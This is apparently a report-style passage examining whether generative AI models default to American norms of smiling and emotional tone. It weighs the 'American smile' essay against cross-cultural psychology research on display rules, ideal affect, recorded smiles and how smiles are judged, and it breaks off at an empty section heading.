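# Cultural Norms of Emotional Expression in Generative Models

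## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

Generative models are AI systems that produce text or pictures in response to a written prompt. The faces in the pictures have expressions and the text has a tone, even when the user asked for neither. People in different countries disagree about when to smile, how much feeling to show and what counts as polite, so no single expression or tone suits everyone. Psychologists have measured these differences for decades. More recently, critics and researchers have asked whether the models follow the norms of one country, usually the United States, and whether such a model can be said to serve people everywhere.

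### An essay about selfies

Jenka Gurfinkel made an early version of this claim in her March 2023 essay *AI and the American Smile*. Gurfinkel, a designer who had emigrated from the Soviet Union to the United States, had seen 18 pictures on Reddit that a user made with the image model Midjourney. They showed groups from history taking "selfies", such as samurai, French soldiers of the First World War, Aztec warriors and Spanish conquistadors. Every group crowded into the frame in the same way, with the same broad smile. To Gurfinkel they looked like present-day Americans in costume. She blamed training data dominated by a culture that smiles for the camera, and warned of "a new visual monoculture of facial expressions". For contrast, she included old photographs of Native American men and a real selfie by Eastern European soldiers. She also cited research on smiling, including Maria Arapova's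 survey of how people react to a stranger's glance.

The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes, in a post also titled *AI and the American Smile*, pointed out that the prompt for the pictures included the words "Everyone smiling directly at the camera." The simplest reading of the series therefore fails, because smiles drawn on request are evidence only that the model follows requests. Downes also argued that broad smiles are to be expected because most real selfies show them, though he gave no count. He added that since no Aztec ever took a selfie, there is no fact about what one would have looked like.

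The point about Aztecs is right, but it doesn't extend to Russians or Japanese people, who take selfies all the time. Anyone can collect those selfies and count the smiles. Most of Gurfinkel's own comparisons are too loose to test the claim. A formal portrait from 1865 is a different kind of picture from a selfie, and she concedes that outsiders with their own view of Native people took the historical photographs. The soldiers' selfie allows a comparison between pictures of the same kind, but it is only one example.

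The series is still useful as a small, informal experiment on how changing a group's name changes the picture. According to KMWorld's *When AI's eyes are smiling*, its maker reused one prompt and changed only the era and the nationality. The costumes changed, but the pose and the smile did not. The instruction to smile explains why every face has a smile. It explains less well why the smiles are so alike, although the word "selfie" probably pulls toward one kind of grin too. KMWorld's writer later asked Google's Gemini for a selfie of Native American warriors in the mid-1800s, a request that, as reported, did not mention smiling. Gemini declined to draw it and instead described a picture it could offer, in which the group smiles and laughs together. This is only one verbal description, and the request still included the word "selfie". The essay is best treated as the source of a hypothesis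 that needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Three claims in one

Gurfinkel claims that models have a default expression, that this default matches one culture's norm, and that it persists when the user names another culture. Each claim could be true without the others.

A default is what a model produces when the prompt does not specify the expression or tone. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), an evaluation of image models, saw a default of another kind when requests for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Some accepted that a model needs a default for ambiguous requests, but objected that it was always a Western one. To find a model's default expression, a researcher can request pictures of people without mentioning emotion and count the expressions that appear. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) includes such a baseline in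 its set of 56,000 faces, which four Western and four Chinese image models generated with either no emotion specified or one of six named emotions. A model may also have several defaults. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), 72.9% of the women and 29.5% of the men in 602 generated pictures smiled, so an overall smiling rate would describe neither group.

It is harder to test whether a default matches one culture's norm, because that requires measuring the norm in several cultures. Without those measurements, it is too easy to call a default "American." In *Social regulation of emotion*, Kappas criticizes a similar habit in psychology, where researchers who observe an unexpected expression often explain it after the fact by appeal to a cultural rule. This makes their theory very hard to disprove. Critics of AI can make the same mistake if they see a wide smile, remember that Americans smile widely,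 and conclude that the default is American without comparing other cultures.

A rival explanation is that the model's default follows an employer's rules about emotion rather than a nation's. *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace* reports that service jobs worldwide tend to require "service with a smile", while the prevailing norm inside organizations, at least in Western societies, is to restrain even positive emotions. A chatbot that greets every question with enthusiasm may therefore resemble a shop assistant on duty more than an American at home. In this report, a service persona means a uniformly positive, helpful manner kept up whatever the cultural setting. An American default should be close to what Americans do or approve of, whereas a service persona may be more positive than that. Americans could then be the nearest population to the model and still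 be a poor match for it, so a study that reports only which country is nearest cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Testing persistence requires comparing a prompt that names no country with the same prompt when it names one. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, though for scenes in general and not for smiles. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each in English with no place named. Then they added a place and translated the prompt into a language spoken there, for 31 pairings of language and place. Commercial image systems silently rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image, so the team compared the rewritten texts. They converted each text into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and calculated one minus the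 cosine similarity of the two vectors. The result is zero when the vectors point the same way and increases as the meanings diverge.

Naming the United States changed the rewritten prompt least, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.31 across three systems. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 on one of them. The American scores are lower partly because those prompts share English with the baseline. But Germany had the third-smallest change, after the United Kingdom and ahead of English-speaking Australia, so language probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

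The Finnish case also shows that a model can abandon its default and still be inaccurate. Urman and colleagues found that the rewriting added snow, pine and birch to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics. An image model could likewise replace smiles with scowls on every Russian face it draws, which would be no closer to how Russians look. A test of persistence therefore needs a human benchmark too.

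### Feeling, showing and reading

A display rule is a learned social norm about when, to whom and how strongly a person should show an emotion. For example, someone might smile when unwrapping an ugly sweater in front of the aunt who knitted it, then laugh about it later with a sibling. The person is equally disappointed both times, but the rule changes what they show. *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* lists several ways people follow such rules, including dampening, intensifying, neutralizing and masking a reaction. Because the rules depend on the audience, even one country has many rules for a single emotion. Monaghan, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *The Expression Regulation Scale (ERS)*, measured norms for 64 emotions in the United Kingdom, separately for public and private settings and for close and distant company. A prompt for "a British man"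 does not specify the emotion, the setting or the company.

Ideal affect means the emotional states a person would like to feel, while actual affect means the states they do feel. Two colleagues who finish the week equally tired have the same actual affect but different ideal affect if one wishes for a loud party and the other for a quiet lake. The usual questionnaire asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they feel a state such as "excited" or "calm" in a typical week, and then how much they would ideally like to feel it. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooled such answers from more than 31,000 people. Actual and ideal affect correlated at 0.44 for excited states and 0.28 for calm ones, so how calm people feel only weakly predicts how calm they want to feel. Ideal affect also doesn't determine what people think they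 should show, since a person can long for excitement and still consider it rude to express it in a meeting.

Psychologists describe feelings by their valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Panic and excitement are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Excitement is a high-arousal positive state, while the peace of an evening by the lake is a low-arousal positive one. A researcher who scores a model's outputs only as positive or negative is measuring only valence. A gentle smile and an open-mouthed grin then get the same score, although the difference between them may be what two cultures disagree about.

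Feeling an emotion, showing it and recognizing it in someone else are separate things, and studies differ in which they measure. Yeung, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?*, compared how often people said they felt various emotions with how often they said they expressed them, first in 48 nations and then in 65. People were more likely to under-express negative emotions than positive ones. The researchers also warn that beliefs about how emotions should be shown can differ substantially from what people do. A model could therefore match a country's stated norms but not its people's behavior, or the reverse.

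Cultures also differ in how people read expressions. People from the United States tend to look at the mouth when they judge another person's emotion, while people from Japan tend to look at the eyes, according to Open Oregon's *Culture and Emotion*. Two viewers can therefore see different emotions in the same generated face.

A generated picture of a face has no person behind it, so there is no feeling for a display rule to dampen or amplify. Researchers can still compare human data with how models show emotion (how often the faces smile, how effusive the text is) and how they read it (which emotion a model assigns to a person in a photograph or a story). Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a language model might correctly predict that a Japanese employee would hide his pride, but still congratulate a Japanese user effusively.

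### Where a model's manner comes from

Developers train these models in two main stages. In the first, the training procedure repeatedly adjusts a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, called the corpus. An image model trains on captioned pictures and learns to produce a picture that fits a caption. Both kinds of model pick up whatever is common in their corpus. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the training objective for text as encouraging a model to learn how a particular population speaks. If most pictures of people in a corpus are smiling, posed photographs, an image model will probably produce smiling faces.

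The second stage is preference tuning. Human raters, or a scorer trained on their choices, judge which outputs are better, and further training makes similar outputs more likely. Sorensen and colleagues object that this fits a model to an "average" preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also warns that tuning on pooled preferences may encode one consensus set of values. Suppose six in ten raters slightly prefer an upbeat answer. A tuned model may then give upbeat answers nearly every time, even to people who find them insincere. The raters are also judging an assistant, and may reward cheerfulness that they would find odd in a neighbor. So preference tuning could produce a service persona even if the raters came from many countries.

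Users can try to move a model off its default with a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a person of a named nationality or group ("answer as a retired teacher from Osaka"). Researchers use persona prompts heavily because they are easy to write and vary. These prompts test how a model writes as a member of a group, but not how it writes to one. A retired teacher in Osaka who asks for help with a letter wants the model to write to her in a way she finds fitting, probably without having to request it. Sorensen and colleagues add that steering a model toward a broadly defined group risks stereotyping its members.

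Pluralistic alignment is the goal of making a model serve people with differing values and norms. It comes in several kinds, and a model with a strong default may satisfy one but fail another.

### What "culture" stands for

In most of this research, "culture" means nationality. Researchers record the country where a participant lives or was born, average the answers, and call the result that country's norm. This average can hide large differences within a country. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules* describes a 1993 study in which David Matsumoto found that display rules differ among ethnic groups in the United States. The Akan, whose proverbs about emotion are the subject of their own literature, are one people within Ghana. Tsai and colleagues found that the feelings people value also vary with class, gender and age. An "American default" might therefore be the way young,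 middle-class Americans express emotion, or the way American women in customer-facing jobs do.

The samples also introduce distortion, because most research on ideal affect has used university students. In the 48-nation study by Yeung and colleagues, the average participant was 25 years old and 60% of participants were women. National samples ranged from 831 people in Hungary to 101 in Germany, so a model that matched the German data would be matching 101 people, most of them probably young.

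## Questionnaires on how emotions should be shown and which are prized

Psychologists have mostly studied display rules by asking people about them. The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the concept in 1969. In their theory, an inborn program links each basic emotion to a facial expression, so a frightened person anywhere makes roughly the same face. Display rules, which are learned, determine how much of that face other people see.

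### A stressful film in two countries

Friesen tested the idea in an unpublished 1972 doctoral dissertation, which Matsumoto (1990) describes in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*. American and Japanese participants watched a stressful film, either alone or with an experimenter present. Both groups showed the same signs of disgust, fear and distress when alone, but the Japanese participants smiled to mask their negative feelings when the experimenter was present.

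As late as 1990, Friesen's study was the only cross-cultural study to have documented display rules, and it is weak evidence for a general claim about Japan. Friesen inferred the rule from the behavior it was supposed to explain. The experimenter was also a stranger with some authority, so the smiles might reflect a rule about strangers, a rule about superiors, or politeness to the person running the study.

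Matsumoto showed photographs of six emotional expressions to 42 students in San Francisco and 45 in Osaka, without naming the emotions. The students rated, from 0 to 8, how appropriate it would be for them to show each expression in eight situations, such as with family, in public or with someone of higher status.

Averaged over all situations, the Japanese students rated anger, fear and surprise as more appropriate to show than the Americans did, contrary to the stereotype of open Americans and guarded Japanese. The Americans were more accepting of disgust and sadness among family and friends. For happiness, the difference depended on the audience. The two groups gave nearly identical ratings to showing it with family (7.76 for Americans, 7.64 for Japanese) and with casual acquaintances (7.34 and 7.47), but the Americans gave higher ratings to showing it in public (7.56 and 6.40) and to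 people of higher status (7.38 and 6.64). So a broad smile might suit both countries in a generated family snapshot but only the United States in a generated picture of a commuter.

These ratings also don't fit the results of Friesen's film experiment, in which the Japanese viewers were the ones who smiled. The Japanese students considered fear in front of a superior more appropriate than the Americans did (3.84 against 2.21), and the two groups hardly differed on disgust. Matsumoto explains that people inherit display rules as values but learn behavior by watching others, so their values and behavior can differ. He adds that he might have got different answers if he had asked what people would do instead of what was appropriate.

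### What a respondent is asked

The later surveys use a questionnaire that asks something closer to the second question. Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2005), in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge*, introduced it as the Display Rule Assessment Inventory. A respondent might read, for example, that she is in a restaurant with a female acquaintance and feels angry toward her. She then picks what she should do from six options:

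- show more than she feels
- show it as she feels it
- show it while smiling at the same time
- show less than she feels
- hide it behind a smile
- show nothing

The questionnaire repeats this for seven emotions (anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and for many partners, in public and in private, so each person gives 294 answers.

The researchers combine the answers into one score by placing the six options on a scale, based on how often respondents chose each. "Show nothing" is at one end and "show more than you feel" is at the other. A person's position on the scale is their overall expressivity, which ranges from 0 to 1.10.

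The score mostly reflects rules about showing negative emotions, not how much people smile, because five of the seven emotions are clearly negative and only happiness is clearly positive. Two of the six options use a smile to control another emotion, and neither is at the expressive end of the scale, so a country where people smile through their anger could have a modest score and still smile a lot. *When to Laugh When to Cry* reports that the rules for joy are weaker than those for negative emotions and that the rules differ from one positive emotion to another, which a single score can't show.

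### Thirty-two countries

Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping expressive differences around the world*, gave this questionnaire to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Everywhere, people endorsed showing more emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders, and some control of expression overall. Overall expressivity varied with how individualistic a country was, meaning how far its culture puts a person's own wishes above those of the group.

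The differences between countries are small compared with the range of individual answers. Country averages range from 0.399 in Hong Kong to 0.523 in Zimbabwe, a gap of about a ninth of the full range of scores. The United States (0.519) and Canada (0.520) are almost the same. A model that matched the American average on this measure would match the Canadian and Zimbabwean averages about as well, so the match would not show that its manner is specifically American.

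### Migration or individualism

Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity*, reanalyzed the 32-country data with a different explanation in mind. Where people from many places settle together, they lack a common language and shared rules about emotion. They can't guess what a neighbor feels from the situation, so it helps if everyone shows their feelings plainly. In a country whose people have lived together for centuries, they can rely more on shared expectations to tell what others feel.

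The team measured this as historical heterogeneity, the number of countries where the ancestors of today's population lived in 1500. The United States has 83 source countries and Japan has one. Across the 32 countries, heterogeneity correlated with expressivity at 0.50, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation among country averages.

| Country | Expressivity | Source countries since 1500 | Individualism (0–100) |
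|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 0.523 | 3 | no score |
| United States | 0.519 | 83 | 91 |
| Nigeria | 0.506 | 3 | 30 |
| Brazil | 0.495 | 25 | 38 |
| Poland | 0.477 | 3 | 60 |
| Japan | 0.464 | 1 | 46 |
| Germany | 0.455 | 7 | 67 |
| Switzerland | 0.446 | 12 | 68 |
| Russia | 0.432 | 5 | 39 |
| Hong Kong | 0.399 | 3 | 25 |

The table's figures, from Rychlowska and colleagues, give little support to a simple split between West and East. Germany and Switzerland score below Japan on expressivity. Heterogeneity groups Brazil with the United States and Poland with Japan, and the four countries rank in the same order on heterogeneity as on expressivity. Individualism does not explain Brazil's position, since Brazil scores lower on it than Japan or Poland but is more expressive than both. Heterogeneity also fails to match expressivity in some countries. Zimbabwe and Nigeria have only three source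 countries each but are among the most expressive of the 32. Poland, which also has three, is close to the 32-country average and hardly belongs at a restrained extreme.

Rychlowska and colleagues argue that heterogeneity explains variation that individualism does not. In a regression with seven predictors, heterogeneity accounted for 18% of the variance by itself, while the individualism score in the table also remained significant. But only 22 countries had data on all seven, which is very few for separating overlapping predictors. In a smaller model, two measures of individualism had opposite signs, although one is partly an average of the other. When the team merged its three individualism measures into one, individualism dropped out and heterogeneity stayed.

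Simple correlations from the published country data are less favorable to heterogeneity. In the 30 countries with an individualism score, expressivity correlates with individualism at about 0.62 and with heterogeneity at about 0.57. Without the United States, Canada and Australia, the three countries with the most sources, the correlation between heterogeneity and expressivity falls from 0.50 to about 0.27. Excluding them is a harsh test of a theory about migration, since these major immigrant societies should count as some evidence for it. Still, the data show that both factors matter somewhat and are hard to separate, not that heterogeneity matters more.

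Individualism does not fully explain why display rules differ between countries. In *The contribution of individualism vs. collectivism to cross-national differences in display rules*, Matsumoto, Takeuchi and colleagues measured each participant's individualism in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia, and still found country differences in display rules after controlling for it.

Neither explanation works well for what people report showing, as opposed to what they think people should show. Across their 48 nations, Yeung and colleagues found that neither heterogeneity nor individualism predicted the gap between felt and expressed emotion. National development did predict it, at least for negative emotions, which people held back more in countries with higher trust, better institutions and higher living standards. The gap was largest in Switzerland and smallest in Ghana.

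Their figures for positive emotions complicate the geographic pattern further. On a scale where 4 means a couple of times a week, 5 once a day and 6 a couple of times a day, respondents in the United Kingdom reported expressing positive emotions least often (4.25), just below Hong Kong and Japan. Poland was at 4.39, Brazil at 5.57 and Ghana at 6.31. The United States, at 5.24, was close to the 48-nation average of 5.12. The positive emotions include quiet ones such as calm and serenity, so the scores don't simply measure how often people smile. But by these reports Americans are not unusually demonstrative, which weakens the view that a very cheerful model resembles a typical American.

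### Why people think others smile

In a second study, Rychlowska and colleagues surveyed 726 people in Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and the United States, each in their native language. Without seeing any faces, participants rated to what extent each of 15 feelings or motives would cause a person in their culture to smile.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. The three resulting groups matched three kinds of smile in an existing theory. A pleasure smile comes from being happy or in a good mood. An affiliative smile signals friendly intent, as when someone "wants to be a close friend of yours." A dominance smile manages rank, as when someone "feels superior to you." The researchers had drawn up the 15 items before that theory existed, so they can't have chosen them to fit it.

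A separate analysis sorted the respondents into two clusters. Most people from the United States, Canada and New Zealand fell into the cluster that gave more weight to friendly motives, while most people from Japan, India, Indonesia, France and Germany fell into the one that gave more weight to motives related to rank. Israelis split about evenly. The share of a country's respondents in the friendly cluster correlated with heterogeneity at 0.82 and with individualism at 0.78, but nine countries are too few to tell confidently which is the better predictor.

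The dominance group also includes the motives "wants to sell you something" and "wants you to like them." In these answers, a salesperson's smile therefore belongs with the smiles of people who want to control you. Most French, German and Japanese respondents were in the cluster that found such motives more plausible. A reasonable guess is that a service persona arouses more suspicion in those countries, though the study asked only about human smiles.

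### What people would like to feel

Researchers have separately studied which feelings people prize. In 2006, Jeanne Tsai and two colleagues proposed affect valuation theory, which holds that culture shapes ideal affect (the feelings people want to have) more than actual affect (the feelings they do have), while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect. They also proposed that people act to reach the states they value, for instance through the products they buy and the people they befriend.

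The theory also predicts that European Americans will value high-arousal positive states such as excitement more than East Asians do, and low-arousal ones such as calm less. American culture encourages people to influence their surroundings, which excitement helps them do, while East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, and calm helps them pay attention to those around them.

Tsai and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of the original answers from 124 datasets, collected between 2002 and 2023. Their cultural comparison included 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians. Results are given below as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals around their group's average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

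| Ideal states | European Americans and East Asians | East Asian Americans and East Asians | European Americans and East Asian Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | 0.32, European Americans higher | 0.22, East Asian Americans higher | 0.11, European Americans higher |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | 0.15, European Americans higher | 0.22, East Asian Americans higher | 0.08, not significant |
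| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | 0.51, East Asians higher | 0.43, East Asians higher | 0.04, not significant |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | 0.22, East Asians higher | 0.20, East Asians higher | 0.01, not significant |
| Positive minus negative states | 0.48, European Americans higher | 0.42, East Asian Americans higher | 0.03, not significant |

The prediction about excitement held up, but the one about calm failed because European Americans valued calm more than East Asians did, perhaps partly because they came to value it more over the two decades. The largest differences concern negative states. No group wants to feel dull or nervous, but East Asians object less. Overall, European Americans want more good feeling and less bad feeling, whereas East Asians accept more of a mixture. This would be a better summary than "excitement against calm".

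There was more support for the theory's broader claim that cultures differ more in how people would like to feel (ideal affect) than in how they do feel (actual affect). For positive states, the cultural differences averaged 0.18 in ideal affect and 0.06 in actual affect.

All three groups also valued calm above excitement. European Americans valued excitement more than the other two groups did, but they still averaged 0.98 for calm states and 0.68 for excited ones, on a scale where zero is each person's own average across all the states they rated. A constantly excited assistant would be a poor match for how European Americans say they want to feel, although people may enjoy a mood in an assistant that they don't seek for themselves.

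These effect sizes also imply that most variation lies within groups. With a d of 0.32, a randomly chosen European American will value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Group membership accounts for roughly 2.5% of the variation between people, and about 6% for the largest difference in the table. An image or language model that treated every Japanese user as averse to excitement would be wrong about many of them.

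### How far the answers can be trusted

People in some countries favor the middle of a rating scale and people in others favor the ends, which can create apparent cultural differences where none exist or hide real ones. Tsai and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each person's average across all states from each rating, then dividing by the spread of that person's ratings. The pattern was similar with and without the correction. Because this correction sets everyone's average to zero, it can't show whether one group wants more of every feeling. Yeung and colleagues tried comparable corrections, and the link between national development and holding back negative emotion remained.

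Translation also causes problems. The ideal affect questionnaire exists in at least 12 languages, and researchers have sometimes dropped "euphoria" because many participants didn't know the word. Tsai and colleagues found that the items clustered in much the same way in all three cultural groups. But only five of the 16 sets passed a stricter test of whether people with the same underlying feeling would give the same rating. The team attributes the failures to people's habits in using the rating scale.

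The group labels are rough as well. According to the *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, more than a third of the "East Asians" were Hong Kong Chinese, and the "European Americans" included 775 Canadians. African Americans and Latinos fell into a residual category outside the comparison, so the "American" ideal here reflects only part of the country's population. The dataset has 302 Poles but no group of Russians, so it can't be used to examine the contrast between American and Russian smiles that Gurfinkel had in mind.

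The display-rule surveys also relied on young people. The average respondent in the 32-country survey was under 23, and Denmark and Russia contributed only 53 people each. The meta-analysis also relied on students, but its main findings held in samples from the wider community. No such check is available for the display-rule scores, and older people may not follow the rules that these young respondents endorsed.

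Self-report is the hardest of these problems to fix with statistics. The display-rule answers are beliefs about how people should behave. The frequencies that Yeung and colleagues collected are closer to behavior but still rely on memory. Establishing how often people in a country actually smile requires recordings of their faces.

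## Recorded smiles and judgements of smiling people in different countries

The largest set of recordings comes from market research, in which companies pay people to watch advertisements in front of a webcam. *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling* (Girard and McDuff, 2017) measured smiling in such videos of 866,726 people from 31 countries.

### Faces watching advertisements

Each participant sat at a computer in a research facility and watched one to ten ads, which averaged about 33 seconds. Human coders marked the video frames in which a person raised the corners of the lips. They followed the Facial Action Coding System, a manual that describes expressions as combinations of small muscle movements. The researchers trained software to detect smiles using 80,000 of these frames and tested it on 900,000 frames of other people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the software agreed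 with the coders at 0.83 on how much of each video a person spent smiling. The coders agreed with one another at 0.91.

For each participant, Girard and McDuff took the ad that produced the most smiling and recorded the share of it that the person spent smiling, then averaged these shares by country. Americans smiled the most of any nationality, for an average of 12.5% of the ad, while Indonesians averaged 1.7%. In a 33-second ad, that is about four seconds for Americans and half a second for Indonesians.

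The ranking below the United States is less predictable. Egypt came second at 10.9%, ahead of the United Kingdom at 9.3%. Russia, at 6.5%, was slightly above the average of the 31 countries, while Japan (2.8%) and India (2.4%) were near the bottom.

The American figure is one of the least certain, because it comes from only 897 people, compared with 332,673 in India. Participants also watched ads from their own country. This avoided language problems, but Girard and McDuff acknowledge that Americans may have smiled more because their ads were funnier. Using each person's highest score is also a problem, because people who watch more ads have more chances to reach a high one.

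Smiling correlated at 0.56 with historical heterogeneity and at 0.40 with individualism. When the researchers entered six national characteristics together, only heterogeneity was significant. In the published country figures, the correlation with individualism depends on the United States and the United Kingdom, which have two of the three smallest samples. Without them, it becomes slightly negative, while the correlation with heterogeneity falls only to about 0.42. These results support heterogeneity more strongly than the display-rule questionnaires did.

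Where people are recorded also affects how countries compare. Girard and McDuff describe an earlier study in which they and a colleague recorded 740,984 people from 12 countries, some in research facilities and some at home. People from more individualist countries smiled more in the facilities but less at home. The 31-country study used only facility recordings, so its ranking might be different if people were recorded at home.

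Laboratory studies avoid the problem of different ads by giving everyone the same task. In *Investigating Culture and Emotion*, Tsai (2024) reviews her comparisons of European Americans and Asian Americans. European Americans smiled more, both when they argued with their partners and when they relived happy events. Because of Friesen's film experiment, she had expected Asian Americans to smile more at unpleasant moments to mask their feelings. The groups hardly differed in heart rate, sweating or how much negative emotion they showed. This is good evidence that people can differ in how much they smile while their bodies react alike, though both groups lived in the United States.

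The 2017 Gallup World Poll asked nearly 149,000 people in 142 countries whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. Niedenthal and colleagues (2019), in *Historical Migration Patterns Shape Contemporary Cultures of Emotion*, report that heterogeneity predicted these answers even after accounting for national wealth and present-day ethnic diversity. These answers are also self-reports, but they cover smiles for any reason. Within the United States, people also smiled and laughed more in states that had historically received more immigrants.

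### Smiles in official photographs

Smiles in official portraits are posed, unlike those of people watching ads. In *Leaders’ Smiles Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect*, Tsai, Ang and colleagues (2016) coded 3,372 official photographs of legislators from ten countries, taken from parliamentary websites in 2013. They also used questionnaires on ideal affect, most collected in 2005, from 1,267 university students in the same countries.

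The coders counted any expression with raised lip corners as a smile. They classed a smile as "excited" if it also had wrinkles at the corners of the eyes and parted lips, and as "calm" if it had the wrinkles but the lips were closed.

Among legislators, 97% of Americans smiled, as did 93% of Germans, 90% of the French and 89% of South Koreans. China was the only country where fewer than half smiled (45%). Excited smiles were much rarer. They were most common in the United States (26%), followed by Germany and the United Kingdom (21% each) and South Korea (20%), compared with 3% in China. About seven in ten American legislators smiled without any eye wrinkles, so their smiles counted as neither excited nor calm. The researchers suggest that retouching may have removed some of the wrinkles.

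Countries whose students valued excitement more had a larger share of legislators with excited smiles, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between valuing calm and calm smiles was 0.75, although calm smiles appeared in no more than 8% of any country's photographs. Both correlations held when Tsai and colleagues controlled for democracy, human development or national income, but neither remained significant when they controlled for individualism. With ten countries, the study can't separate the effect of what people want to feel from that of the broader cultural difference between independence and interdependence.

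Whether legislators smiled at all correlated very closely with the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.93), and ideal affect added no significant explanatory power. A researcher who counts only the presence of a smile may therefore be measuring something close to national development. The type of smile is better evidence of which feelings a culture values.

The gap between the United States and China extends beyond politicians. Among high-ranking officials, chief executives and university presidents, 40% of Americans and 7% of Chinese had excited smiles, and profession made no significant difference. The difference between candidates in the United States and Taiwan was about as large among those who lost elections as among those who won. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs’ smiles with corporate performance* also found that Western chief executives had more intense smiles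 than those from countries such as China, Japan and South Korea, with a large difference of 0.86 standard deviations.

### How recent the photographic smile is

Americans have not always smiled for the camera. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 senior-class portraits from American high school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. These portraits are easy to compare across years because they nearly always show a teenager alone, facing the camera, at the end of school. The researchers measured how far the lips curved upward in each portrait and averaged the results by year. On a separate set of faces, the measure rose with trained coders' ratings of smile strength.

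Smiles quickly became wider and more common from the 1900s to the 1950s. They weakened between the 1950s and the 1960s, then began to increase again. Women smiled more than men throughout the century.

The historian Christina Kotchemidova attributes the change largely to Kodak. Early sitters kept the solemn faces of painted portraits, and photographers told them to "say prunes" to keep their mouths small. To sell cameras for holidays and travel, Kodak then spent decades publishing advertisements full of smiling people. Ginosar and colleagues set out to check Kotchemidova's account, and the yearbooks confirm the timing of the change but can't show that Kodak caused it. The people in the pictures also changed. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s, against almost half by the end of the 1960s, and until the middle of the century high schools left out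 most African Americans.

Even so, the change happened far too fast to be explained by five centuries of migration. Commercial pictures can shift a country's norm for photographs within two generations. The portraits from 1865 that Gurfinkel compared with AI selfies may therefore reflect their period more than their culture.

### How people judge a smiling stranger

How common wide smiles are in a country may not match how favorably people there judge them. In *Be Careful Where You Smile* (2016), Krys, Vauclair and colleagues tested what impression smiles make in 44 cultures. They collected answers from 5,216 people, nearly all students, and analyzed the 4,519 complete ones.

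Each participant saw photographs of eight people, four smiling and four not, and rated each face from 1 to 7 on words such as "smart", "stupid", "honest" and "false". Half of the participants saw the same eight people with the expressions reversed, so the comparison doesn't depend on which people were smiling. Krys and colleagues calculated the effect of smiling in each culture as Cohen's d.

Smiling made people look more intelligent in 18 cultures and less intelligent in six, with no significant difference in the other 20. The six lowest scores came from Japan and the Indian state of Kerala (both −0.41), Iran (−0.40), South Korea (−0.36), Russia (−0.28) and France (−0.16). The highest came from Germany (1.01) and Switzerland (0.96). The United States, at 0.15, was close to the average of all 44. Americans smile a great deal, but smiling had a much smaller effect on how intelligent a stranger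 looked to these American students than to German, Swiss, Malaysian or Chinese students.

Honesty ratings varied less across cultures. Smiling raised them significantly in 37 of the 44 cultures, including Russia, Japan and South Korea. A South Korean participant would therefore tend to see a smiling stranger as more honest but less intelligent. In Indonesia and a few other places, smiling made almost no difference to honesty ratings.

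Krys and colleagues had predicted that the results for intelligence would depend on uncertainty avoidance, which is how far a society tries to make the future predictable. They reasoned that where people regard the future as uncertain, a smile looks foolish because it expresses unjustified confidence. The correlation was 0.63 with the measure of uncertainty avoidance from GLOBE, a large survey of culture and leadership, and it survived controls for income and inequality. With an older and better-known measure of the same name, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, the correlation was in the opposite direction (−0.30) and not significant. The reasoning about confidence may be right, but the evidence for it depends on the choice of measure.

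Their explanation for honesty has more support. A smile is easy to fake, so people who often encounter dishonesty have reason to trust it less. In more corrupt countries, smiling added less to a person's apparent honesty, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.59 in magnitude across three corruption indices. Historical heterogeneity, the best predictor of how much people smile, had almost no correlation with the effect of smiling on apparent intelligence (0.09).

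Across the 18 countries with a single sample in both studies, the time people spent smiling at ads correlates at only about 0.3 with the effect of a smile on apparent intelligence. In China, for example, people smiled little at ads but rated smiling strangers as considerably more intelligent than unsmiling ones.

The American sample was only 79 people, and the photographs also limit what these ratings can show. Four of the eight people pictured were European American, two were African American and two were Indian, so participants in Japan and Korea judged no East Asian faces. The photographs also didn't show why anyone was smiling. This may matter a lot in Russia, where, according to a well-known saying, smiling without a reason is a sign of stupidity. Generated portraits, too, usually show a stranger smiling at the viewer for no visible reason.

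### Russians and strangers

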